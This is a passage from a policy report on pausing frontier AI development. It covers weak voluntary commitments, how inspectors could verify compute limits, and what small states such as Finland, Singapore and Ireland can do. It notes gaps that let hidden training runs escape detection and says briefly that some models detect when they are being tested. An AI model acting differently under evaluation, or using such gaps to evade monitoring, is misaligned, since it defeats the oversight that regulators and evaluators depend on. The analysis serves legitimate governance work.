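The signatories want companies and governments to share timely information about serious cyberattacks, failures of control and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". This is broader than California's definition of an incident, because it would plausibly cover a model that crossed a dangerous threshold in training, even if nothing had gone wrong yet. But the wording gets weaker as it gets more specific. The signatories are "committed" to information sharing in general, "recognize the value" of better reporting arrangements,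 and will explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. The French communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc's report notes the absence of shared risk limits. In an earlier essay, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA said it wanted an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors. The new body would set common red lines and check that developers respected them. CeSIA expects companies to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles.

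Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made a similar point to Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. He did not object to the declaration's contents but said they would never work without regulators to follow up on them. He said anyone who trusts voluntary standards should talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian town where a shooter killed several people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier without telling the police.

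Neither Macron nor the companies appear to have answered CeSIA directly. Macron's view on the day was that everyone's commitment would guarantee safety, which CeSIA doubts. A better defence would be that a binding text would have taken years and might have lost the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas in this one both companies accepted that shutdowns during training are a legitimate subject. This achievement is modest and will matter only if a government builds on it.

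### Does monitoring lead to a pause, or replace one?

Supporters of monitoring can point to the ban on nuclear testing. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work out how a network of seismometers could detect underground explosions. The superpowers were not close to a complete ban at the time, but the scientists went on to run three large international trials of their network. When governments agreed on a comprehensive test ban in 1996, they already had a tested design for its monitoring system. That system has since detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

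People can build ways to check a ban before anyone has agreed to one, and doing so can make agreement easier. Monitoring also gets rival experts used to working together and produces evidence. In November, Burnham could cite AISI's test results, which were much firmer evidence than peers had when they debated a moratorium in January.

Sceptics can cite the same history. The process took 20 years, during which the nuclear powers exploded hundreds more bombs, and the treaty is still not in force. If the developers' own forecasts are even roughly right, governments won't have that long to act on AI.

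They can also say that ministers use monitoring to change the subject. Evan Solomon sidestepped the question about slowing Canada's adoption of AI the day after his government signed the Paris Call. Having a safety institute and a declaration to mention made that easier.

How serious this worry is depends largely on whether companies keep promises that nobody enforces. The Seoul commitments are the best test because they include something close to a pause. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, if they could not keep a model below them, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

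By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by March 2025. Mistral, which has now signed the Paris Call, was among the eight that had not. Google had a framework, but after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that month, it took weeks to publish the accompanying safety information. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its commitments, and Google said it was honouring them.

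Companies did no better on an earlier set of promises, the voluntary pledges they made to the Biden administration in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about those pledges. The average score was only a little over 50%, although OpenAI got 83%. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they didn't disclose, which the study couldn't measure. Any commitment that outsiders must check through a company's public disclosures has the same limitation.

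The companies have also weakened their own pledges to stop. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. The version in force since February 2026 dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Both changes follow from the companies' view that a company achieves little by pausing on its own. However, they make pledges to pause least reliable during intense competition, when governments would most want to rely on them.

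This record suggests that a government shouldn't count a voluntary promise as a step toward a pause unless it can enforce the promise. A company may still restrain itself, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run in November after dropping its formal pledge. It's too early to judge legal duties. The EU's powers are a few months old and New York's law hasn't taken effect, so nobody yet knows how companies will behave when a late report costs them money.

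### What a pause would need besides reports

To halt a training run based on a report, a government would first need a capability threshold that two competent testers would apply in the same way. Developers have thresholds in their frameworks, but each company writes its own. The Paris signatories have promised a common framework for evaluating models, which could produce shared tests, but they have not promised to agree on what score is too high.

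Khan points out that recursive self-improvement and loss of control have no accepted measurement, and that OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop one with the companies it is measuring. Lawmakers therefore rely on training compute instead, which everyone can know in advance but which is a poor guide to what a particular model can do.

Officials would also need the power to stop training. Neither the European Commission's power over sales in Europe nor the export controls the White House used against Anthropic in June clearly gives them that power.

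Then somebody has to verify that the company has stopped. This would be fairly simple for one company in a country with functioning courts, since officials could inspect the data centre and employees could go to prison for lying. Verification is much harder between rival states, and most proposals for it start with the chips.

### How inspectors could check chips and data centres

To detect a training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, inspectors would look for the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for about a month, or 10,000 running for nearly ten months. The H100, a standard training chip of recent years, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a large run, so reaching the threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

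With cooling, 100,000 of these chips draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Such a site needs new power lines and a lot of cooling equipment, so satellites and planning records will reveal it. But 10,000 chips draw only about 14 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply. Lord Tarassenko's objection that a moratorium would be unenforceable is therefore weak for a fast training run, which needs the larger site, but fairly strong for a slower run on fewer chips. Newer chips make a run easier to hide, because fewer of them can do the same work.

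One response is to track the chips themselves. A handful of companies make nearly all of them, so governments could register each chip at the factory and later check that it was where its owner claimed. A trusted server could check by sending the chip a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip sold to Norway had not ended up in China, but not what the chip was doing.

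MIRI's draft treaty would extend tracking to small clusters. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. The low threshold makes more sense given that 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, so an unregistered cluster of that size would be nearly harmless. But inspectors would have to monitor many universities and small companies that have no plans to build a superintelligence.

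Inside a known data centre, inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. Training a large model from scratch requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a chip used to answer customers' questions needs to exchange data with only a few others nearby. Inspectors could therefore measure the traffic between groups of chips, or limit the capacity of the cables connecting them. Limiting capacity would make a large training run impractically slow while still letting the owner serve customers.

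Measuring power and traffic works less well for detecting newer training methods. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and learns from the successful attempts. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look much like a model serving customers. Developers now get much of their progress this way, so inspectors could enforce a ban on older kinds of training runs and still miss much of the development they were meant to stop.

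Yonadav Shavit proposed a more thorough check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were working on. The developer would keep a detailed log of each training run, and inspectors would later repeat randomly chosen parts of the run to check the recorded results. A developer that had secretly trained a bigger model would have fingerprints it couldn't explain. Inspectors would need tamper-resistant chips, a complete register of who owns them, and a way to repeat the work without stealing the developer's secrets. The scheme remains a proposal, and putting suitable chips into most data centres would take years.

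Even a perfect version would only establish how a developer had made a model, not what the model could do. Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure because some models can detect when they are being tested. Inspectors couldn't detect when a researcher thinks of an algorithm that gets round a compute limit. No method can prove that a country has no undeclared chips. It can at most make it expensive and risky to keep a hidden stock large enough to matter.

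Amodei's embedded evaluators would fill some of these gaps, and governments could arrange them domestically fairly quickly. But it is hard to imagine OpenAI giving Chinese evaluators staff-level access, or an AI company in Hangzhou giving it to Americans.

### A model crosses a threshold during training

Suppose a large Californian developer starts a training run in Texas on 1 February 2027 and plans to release the model worldwide in July. The developer has signed the EU's code and the Paris Call. On 1 March a routine test of the half-trained model shows that it can design and run experiments that would improve its own successor, without human help. The company's framework lists this as a dangerous capability, but nothing has escaped and nobody has been hurt.

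The researchers who ran the test know the result that day, and the executives learn it soon afterwards. Under the White House accord, the result should eventually reach a committee of the board. If the company has embedded evaluators, they know too, though whom they may tell depends on their contract.

The AI Office has known about the run since mid-February at the latest, because the company had to notify it that the model would pass 10^25 operations. It knows nothing about the test, and would normally learn the result from the safety report due by the model's release, unless it happened to ask sooner. The Office could then keep the model off the European market in July, but by then the company might have been using it for months to help build the next one.

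The company has no "critical safety incident" to report to California, since nobody is injured and the model has deceived no one. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is not triggered either. If the company assesses the risk of using the model internally, California should receive a summary within about three months, perhaps in late May. California's attorney general could sue if the company had promised in its framework to halt and then did not, but not if it had promised only a careful review.

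The company doesn't have to tell the US government anything. Washington might find out from a voluntary test, or from another company, as it did in June 2026. The Paris Call arguably obliges the company to share a "precursor signal" with some government, but it doesn't specify which one or when. If the company has given AISI early access, AISI will know. A government like Finland's, which has signed the Call but has no way to look inside the company, would have to wait for somebody to tell it.

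Regulators may well learn of a danger fastest from an employee. On 2 March, an engineer who thought the company was hiding a catastrophic danger could go to California's attorney general with legal protection, or write to the AI Office through its whistleblower channel. The Paris signatories have promised similar channels, and that promise may be the most useful part of the declaration.

On 2 March, however, none of these officials clearly has the authority to order the company to stop training. Only the company has that authority, using the shutdown mechanism it promised in Paris. It would have to weigh stopping against a July release and what it believes its rivals are doing.

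Under Amodei's November outline, a regulator that learned of the test could have stopped the run, and embedded evaluators could have confirmed that it had stopped. Neither measure would help if the run were in Shanghai. China's rules on generative AI don't cover models not offered to the public, and the United States and China have not said what would require either country to use their new incident channel.

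## How far a small state's own rules reach

A small state such as Finland or Singapore could pass rules on frontier AI without another government's permission. It could limit what companies do inside the country, such as running a large data centre, and set conditions for selling AI services to residents. If a local company made something that developers or chipmakers need, the state could also decide who may buy it. A developer can avoid the limits on domestic activity by building elsewhere, and the sales conditions by giving up customers in that country. Controls on a needed input are harder to avoid, but few small states have such an input.

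### Why restricted activity moves

Companies will move abroad to avoid a territorial limit only if they can find a site with enough electricity and connectivity, the government there wants their business, and moving costs less than complying. The usual objection to such limits is that companies will move, and British ministers relied on it in September when they rejected a shutdown power, LBC reported.

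Displacement can also be partial. Suppose a ban keeps 100 megawatts of computing out of one country, and 60 megawatts appear next door two years later. The ban has delayed 60 megawatts and prevented the other 40. That difference matters to someone who wants to slow AI development, but not to someone who only wants to protect the local electricity grid.

No small state has banned frontier training, so the closest evidence comes from limits on new data centres in Singapore and Ireland.

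### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

In the five years to early 2021, Singapore approved 14 data centres on state industrial land with a total capacity (the electrical power their computers can draw) of 768 megawatts, up from 307 megawatts in the previous five years, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). The government was worried about electricity and water, so in 2019 it told the industry that it was pausing both the release of state land for data centres and new building on state land already in use. It had finished its review by January 2022. Singapore then had about 1,000 megawatts in operation, and the minister said that approvals would be "more selective", according to the ministry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022).

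Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, had almost no data centre capacity in 2020, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, a regional economic research office. Figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield show that Johor grew from 94 megawatts in 2023 to 1,110 in the first half of 2026, with another 602 under construction and 2,486 more planned (Yaacob, *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*, 2026). Knight Frank, another consultancy, counts 1,118 megawatts in Singapore, so by that count Johor has caught up (BusinessToday, *Johor Propels Malaysia In Asia Pacific As The Region's Largest Data Centre*, 2026). The Singaporean government gives a higher figure for Singapore, more than 1,400 megawatts (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *MDDI's Response to PQ on Data on Total Number and Load Capacity*,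 2026).

Some of Johor's growth was displaced from Singapore, but Johor would probably have grown quickly without the pause. AMRO says that the pause helped to boost investment in Johor, and Singaporean companies such as DayOne and Digital Edge are among those expanding there. But AMRO also credits Malaysia's cheap electricity, plentiful water and neutrality between the United States and China, as well as Johor's closeness to Singapore's undersea cables and engineers. More than 90% of Johor's present capacity opened after 2023, when the pause was already over and the AI boom had begun, although some of those buildings must have been planned during the pause.

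Singapore remained restrictive after the pause. AMRO thinks Singapore's new sustainability conditions may suit smaller operators but are less economical for the giant cloud companies. In 2024 the government announced it would provide at least 300 megawatts of extra capacity, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption* (2025). It has since provisionally awarded 200 megawatts, far less than applicants wanted, and the credit rating agency Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor, according to BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

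Johor then set its own limits. It rejected about 30% of data centre applications between June and October 2024, according to AMRO, mainly because operators hadn't shown that they would use resources sustainably. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) reports that Johor banned two types of data centre that can need up to 50 million litres of water a day in late 2025, and that residents have since held the country's first protests against a data centre complex. Cushman & Wakefield says that Thailand and Indonesia are now taking the overflow from established hubs. Restrictions can therefore spread from one place to the next, though here they did so because of local shortages, and companies have so far kept finding another government that wants their data centres.

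### Dublin's electricity grid

Ireland has about 5.5 million people and one of Europe's largest groups of data centres. In November 2021 its energy regulator, the CRU, told the grid operators to connect a new data centre only if the electricity system could cope with it. The CRU denied that this was a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* describes it as one in practice. RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium* reports that the grid operator EirGrid soon began telling companies it would not connect new sites around Dublin until at least 2028. Business Post's *Eirgrid U-turn on data centres after IDA chief intervenes* reports that EirGrid went back to deciding case by case after the head of IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign investment, personally intervened.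 When a small state depends on foreign technology companies, its own agencies may be the first to oppose a limit on them.

The restrictions did not reduce computing in Ireland. Data centres used 4,012 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2021 and 7,663 in 2025, which raised their share of the national total from 14% to 23%, according to the CSO, the Irish statistics office. Operators were filling buildings that already had connections. Growth did slow, from 31% in 2022 to 20% in 2023 and about 10% in each of the next two years, which suggests a delayed effect. But consumption is still growing, and EirGrid forecast that contracts already signed would increase data centres' demand by more than half between 2025 and 2034.

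This delay matters for a pause because a government that stops approving new sites leaves existing ones running, and sites already under contract will still open over the following years. If Amodei is right that dangerous swarms of agents could be 6 to 12 months away, an Irish-style limit would take effect too late, and officials would have to restrict clusters already operating.

Some investment went elsewhere. The Journal (2024) found operators turning to Aragon in Spain, where the regional government offered tax exemptions and faster permits while planners in Dublin were refusing Google an extension. Ireland got none of the €35 billion that Amazon announced for European data centres that September. *High electricity costs threaten Ireland’s data centre and AI expansion* (Whelan, 2026) puts Amazon's latest plan for Spain at €33.7 billion. An industry group that was lobbying to relax the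 restrictions blamed them for driving projects abroad (*Data centre restrictions driving investment to other countries, says industry group*, The Irish Times, 2024). Amazon may have wanted to spread its investments, since it already had about 30 sites running or planned in Ireland. Paul Deane, an energy researcher at University College Cork, told The Journal that energy is only a small part of the decision about where to invest and that Ireland's favourable taxes and skilled workers count for more.

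Other operators stayed and planned to burn gas on site so that they didn't need the grid. Under a policy the CRU adopted after consulting in 2025, a new data centre must now provide generation or storage to match its maximum demand, and within six years new Irish renewable projects must supply at least 80% of the electricity it uses. KPMG's *Ireland’s data centre policy reset* says development had stalled, but puts Dublin's capacity in mid-2025 at 1,150 megawatts, just behind London's.

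### Would training runs move as easily?

Singapore and Dublin attracted data centres partly because a cloud service responds faster when its computers are near its users. Training a model doesn't depend on nearby users, so a developer can do it in many more places. A developer can even move a training run partway through by copying the model to another data centre, provided it has enough chips free there. In this respect, frontier training could probably move more easily than the two cases suggest.

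A small state's ability to host AI training also depends on the United States, which decides which countries can buy the advanced chips that large models require. Washington has blacklisted companies in Southeast Asia over suspected smuggling to China, and Malaysia has promised to tell its data centres not to host or serve them, according to The Business Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. A country that offered to host a training run banned elsewhere would therefore need American approval. It would probably get that approval under a president who wants American companies to go as fast as possible.

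One of the available sites, a campus in Johor, has computing power equivalent to 584,000 H100 chips, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. If the owner could use all of it for a single training run, the run would pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about five days.

Neither case involved a government restricting data centres because it feared what they might produce. Malaysia had no reason to refuse the data centres Singapore turned away, but it might have had one if Singapore had presented evidence that they endangered both countries. Megawatt figures also don't show whether the limits delayed any AI model. The immediate effect of a training ban would depend mostly on how much of a developer's computing happened in the country. If Norway banned training on a cluster with 5% of a developer's chips, the developer would lose up to 5% of its computing until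 it could build or rent a replacement. It would lose less if it could use the Norwegian chips to answer customers' questions and move training to chips elsewhere.

A host state can also require companies to disclose information, which gives them less reason to leave. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The trade minister wants to know who is behind each site and to stop companies from re-exporting restricted chips. These aims are unrelated to a pause, but most verification plans need a chip register with much the same information. A small state that hosts large clusters could start collecting it now.

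### Bradford's conditions, applied to five million people

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described how European rules spread abroad. On her account, a jurisdiction can regulate companies beyond its borders if it has a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers, and the company must find it impractical or too expensive to treat that market separately. She thought only the EU then met these conditions across many areas of law.

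A state of five million people is too small a market for its own rules to reach far. Bradford told Global Finance in *How the European Union Rules the World* that few companies can afford to abandon Europe, which then had more than 500 million relatively wealthy consumers. Finland and Singapore each have about one hundredth as many. Their residents' wealth helps a little, since they are more likely than most people to pay for an AI subscription.

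A rich small state could meet the condition on capacity by paying for as many safety staff as the EU's AI Office has, though it would be competing for them with the companies it regulates. Political will doesn't depend on size, but governments that want to attract data centres have a reason to be lenient.

Consumers are a good target for regulation because Finns won't move abroad to get a better chatbot. They might use a VPN to appear to be in Sweden, however, and a Finnish company could buy access through a foreign subsidiary. Data centres are capital, which can go elsewhere, so Bradford wouldn't expect a limit on training sites to have the same effect.

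The hardest condition concerns whether a company can treat one country's customers separately. A developer can easily write a Finnish privacy notice or switch off one feature in Finland, but it can't easily give a model a different training history for Finnish customers. This would help the regulator of a large market, because a company that wanted to sell there would have to follow its training rule for all customers. But if a small state's rule is expensive and can't be confined to that state, the company has a good reason to leave, so the rules most likely to spread from small states are those that cost little to follow.

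### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy applied a market rule to OpenAI in 2023. On 20 March a fault in ChatGPT exposed data about users' conversations and subscribers' payments. On 31 March the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, announced that OpenAI must temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy.

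On 12 April the regulator published its conditions for lifting the order, in Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *ChatGPT* (2023). By the end of the month OpenAI had to:

1. explain how it processed people's data, and show new users in Italy the explanation before they signed up;
2. ask users to confirm that they were adults;
3. stop claiming that a contract with users entitled it to train on their data, and rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest" instead;
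4. let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, correct or delete false information about themselves and object to the use of their data in training.

OpenAI also had to run an advertising campaign about these rights, submit a plan for proper age checks, and introduce those checks by 30 September.

OpenAI reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the order and 16 days after the list of demands. Fortune (2023) reports that it had published more about its use of training data. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) says it had also let users keep their data out of training. Security Affairs (2023) quotes the regulator as saying that OpenAI had extended the new information to people across Europe. OpenAI also gave users worldwide the setting that kept their conversations out of training, though it didn't attribute that decision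 to Italy.

This was a success for a national regulator, but a small state couldn't count on repeating it. Italy has about 59 million people. It was also enforcing a privacy law that applies throughout the EU, so OpenAI had to worry that other countries would issue similar orders. A European task force on ChatGPT had already formed by the time the service returned. Most importantly, the demands were easy to meet. OpenAI wrote notices and forms, and didn't have to retrain a model, delay a new one or stop a training run. The Garante said it didn't want to hamper AI's development.

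The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The court ruled that Italy had lost jurisdiction once OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, Rijo explains in *Italian court annuls OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*. It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Under EU privacy law, the country where a company has its main European office takes the lead in regulating it, so Ireland, with 5.5 million people, now has more authority over OpenAI's use of European data than Italy does.

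### Companies that delay or withhold products

The Irish regulator has used this kind of authority on other companies. Google released its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. In June the Irish Data Protection Commission said it hadn't received enough information about privacy, and Google postponed the EU launch until 13 July. A year later the commission asked Meta to suspend a plan to train its AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta did so until May 2025. The Meta case may be the closest a small state has come to influencing how a large developer trains its models. But Meta kept training on other data, and without EU law, an Irish request would have protected only Ireland's residents.

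Companies sometimes withhold products even from a market as large as the EU. In 2024 Meta excluded people and companies in the EU from the licence for its models that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Apple kept its main AI features off iPhones in the EU for several months because of the EU's competition rules. Both companies kept selling and developing the same technology elsewhere.

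After Canada's Parliament required large platforms to pay for news in 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Google threatened to do something similar but then agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year. News was worth more to a search engine than to a social network. A government therefore can't predict a company's response from the country's population alone, because the response also depends on the value of the particular product.

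Companies that threaten to leave may be bluffing. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which 16% of AI start-ups said they were considering stopping AI work or moving because of the EU's draft AI Act. The EU was still negotiating the law, so the start-ups had an incentive to exaggerate. How much a company would lose by leaving is a better guide to whether it will go.

### An illustrative calculation of what leaving would cost

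Axios reported in late September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and this example assumes that it now has one billion, which works out to $70 per user per year. The example also assumes that 40% of people use ChatGPT, both in a state of 5.5 million and in the EU, and that a new model increases sales by 20% wherever OpenAI offers it.

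| Illustrative figures | State of 5.5 million | EU, 450 million |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2.2 million | 180 million |
| Revenue lost by leaving, per year | $154 million | $12.6 billion |
| Share of worldwide revenue | 0.2% | 18% |
| Revenue lost by releasing a new model 60 days late there only | $5 million | $414 million |

These losses can be compared with the cost of complying with three different rules. The first would require incident reports and safety documents, for which the developer might need ten extra staff at $500,000 a year each, or $5 million a year in total. It would lose about 30 times as much by leaving the small state, so it would probably comply.

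If the small state banned sales of a new model until 60 days after its completion, the developer would lose about $5 million in sales there. It would probably accept that loss and launch late only in that state. Even the EU couldn't count on such a rule to delay the worldwide launch, because launching late only in Europe would cost the developer $414 million, while launching late everywhere would cost about $2.3 billion.

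The result changes if the rule covers training. Suppose a state accepted only models whose developer had waited 60 days before using them to build a successor, much as Amodei proposes for the United States. The wait would delay the successor for customers everywhere, not just in Finland. If it delayed one major release a year by 60 days, it would cost the developer $2.3 billion worldwide. The developer would leave a small state that set this rule, losing $154 million, but would comply if the EU set it, to avoid losing $12.6 billion there. It might also try to keep selling its older models in the EU without complying. If the EU allowed that, the developer would lose only the extra sales from new models, about $2.5 billion a year, which is close to the cost of waiting.

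On these assumptions, a market would need about 82 million people before complying with the training rule became cheaper than leaving. The five Nordic countries together have about 28 million. If their residents spent three times the worldwide average, the Nordics would just reach the break-even point together, but none would alone.

These figures are rough because much of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses, which don't spend in proportion to population, and because revenue exceeds profit. A developer might also leave a small market to discourage other states from copying the rule, or obey an expensive rule to avoid looking reckless. But moderate errors wouldn't close the gap between $154 million and $2.3 billion.

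### The Dutch export licences

The Netherlands has much more leverage than most countries of its size because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. ASML had a licence to send one to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, but it lapsed in 2019 and the Dutch government didn't renew it. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

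By 2025, six years later, no Chinese company was selling a substitute. SMIC made fairly advanced chips with ASML's older machines, but the process was slower and more expensive. In September 2023 the Dutch government partly restricted exports of these older machines by requiring licences for the better models, and it added two more models a year later. EU law lets member states impose such controls for public security. China still accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so the controls threatened a large part of ASML's business.

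The Dutch government didn't act alone, however. American officials had lobbied against the SMIC licence before it lapsed, and the 2023 controls followed an understanding with Washington and Tokyo. Because ASML's machines contain American technology, including a light source from San Diego, Washington has a basis for applying its own export rules to them. It applied those rules to some of the older machines in October 2023, and the Dutch took over licensing those machines with their 2024 controls.

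The record shows that the Netherlands can slow China with American support, but not that it could slow OpenAI against American wishes. To slow OpenAI, the Dutch government would have to block ASML from selling machines to the Taiwanese, South Korean and American factories that supply American developers. Washington could respond by cutting off ASML's supply of American parts.

A ban on new EUV machines would also work slowly. ASML ships only a few dozen a year, and the machines already in factories would keep printing chips, so the ban would mainly limit how fast the chip supply could grow. Refusing spare parts and repairs would probably hurt chipmakers much sooner, but it would also stop them from making chips for phones, cars and hospitals, and few supporters of a pause want that.

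### Small states with something to withhold

A few small states have important suppliers to the chip industry, though none has an equivalent of ASML. Switzerland, with about 9 million people, has VAT Group, which says it supplies around three quarters of the vacuum valves in chipmaking equipment. Austria, with about 9.2 million, has IMS Nanofabrication, whose machines draw the master patterns that EUV machines copy onto chips. Qatar, with about 3 million, has in recent years produced close to a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use for cooling.

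Each of these has a weakness as a way to slow AI. Other companies make vacuum valves, and VAT also has a factory in Malaysia. Intel owns most of IMS, and the Japanese company NuFlare sells a competing machine. Chipmakers can recycle some of their helium, and the United States produces plenty. A sudden embargo could still disrupt factories for months, because chipmakers take a long time to approve a new supplier's parts, but the small state would permanently lose some of its customers.

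Singapore has a larger chip industry than any of the three. By its government's count, it makes about a tenth of the world's chips and a fifth of its chipmaking equipment. But foreign companies own most of the factories, and many of the chips are older types for cars and appliances. Norway refines very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon, but much of the raw quartz comes from North Carolina. Both countries could disrupt the supply chain, but neither could stop AI chip production.

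A small supplier would be more effective as part of an agreement among several governments. Withholding Swiss valves and Austrian pattern-drawing machines would matter much more if the Netherlands, Germany and Japan also withheld equipment.

### Local use, developers' conduct and the pace of development

A small state has the most control over how people use AI within its borders. If Finland barred AI agents from hospital networks until an independent tester had approved them, the hospitals would have to obey, and a developer couldn't avoid the rule by moving its data centres. Finnish patients might be safer, or they might wait longer for useful software, but developers would keep training models in either case.

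Small states can influence developers' conduct through rules that cost little to comply with, such as requirements to provide copies of incident reports, privacy notices, whistleblower channels and descriptions of safety tests. A government should probably ask for documents that developers already prepare for larger markets, because a new format would raise the cost without adding much information.

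Changing the pace of development is much harder. A small state could close a large cluster on its territory and slow one developer until it found other chips, or withhold equipment and slow the whole industry some years later, probably causing a serious dispute with Washington. If the illustrative figures are roughly right, a rule on training would have a better chance, but only in a market of tens of millions of people. Finland, Denmark and Ireland belong to a market that large, the EU, and can vote on its laws. Norway applies many EU laws but cannot vote on them. Singapore has no vote either, and it does not belong to a market of that size.

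## Whether small-state diplomacy moves larger powers

A small state that can't slow AI developers through its own rules can still try to persuade governments that can. Finland and Norway made the most prominent attempt so far on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations in New York. A few months is a short time for a diplomatic initiative, but it is enough to check what others did afterwards and whether they were already doing it. Older campaigns by small states, on nuclear weapons and landmines, have had decades to take effect.

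### The text and its 22 signatories

The whole statement, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on about a page. Its signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
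3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The signatories don't ask anyone to pause or slow down, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out. They repeat the warning from scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks, which is the main premise of the case for a pause. But their only response to it is the meeting of states proposed in their third request. They don't say who would set the thresholds or what governments would do after meeting.

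The leaders called for mandatory testing, but they addressed the call to companies, which can't pass laws, and no leader committed to requiring it at home. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed because AI's risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation. Two weeks later his digital minister, Josephine Teo, argued against requiring developers to give the government access to their models.

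The 22 signatories at launch were Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Half of the countries are small states: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Ireland, Moldova, Bahrain and Singapore. The others are Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Türkiye, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Getting countries as different as Germany, Kenya and the Emirates to sign the same text on AI is a respectable diplomatic achievement.

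The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the statement, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). These four countries host nearly every company that a limit on frontier development would restrain. The statement stayed open to other leaders, but any later signatures have attracted little attention, and none appears to have come from these four countries.

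### Why Stubb and Støre stopped short of a pause

In the Norwegian government's press release, as reported in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), Stubb said that countries can compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he prefers cooperation. In the Finnish version, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the third option is to withdraw. It matters which option Stubb was rejecting, because hardly anyone recommends withdrawing from AI, whereas Dario Amodei had asked for a slower pace nine days earlier.

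If he meant slowing down, he described a false choice. Almost everyone who wants a pause in 2026 wants countries to cooperate on it, and governments could cooperate either to slow development or to speed it up.

Støre came closer to the campaigners' position when he said that development of the most advanced models must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control of them. This implies that if control falls behind, developers should slow down until it catches up. The statement he asked other leaders to sign does not include that requirement.

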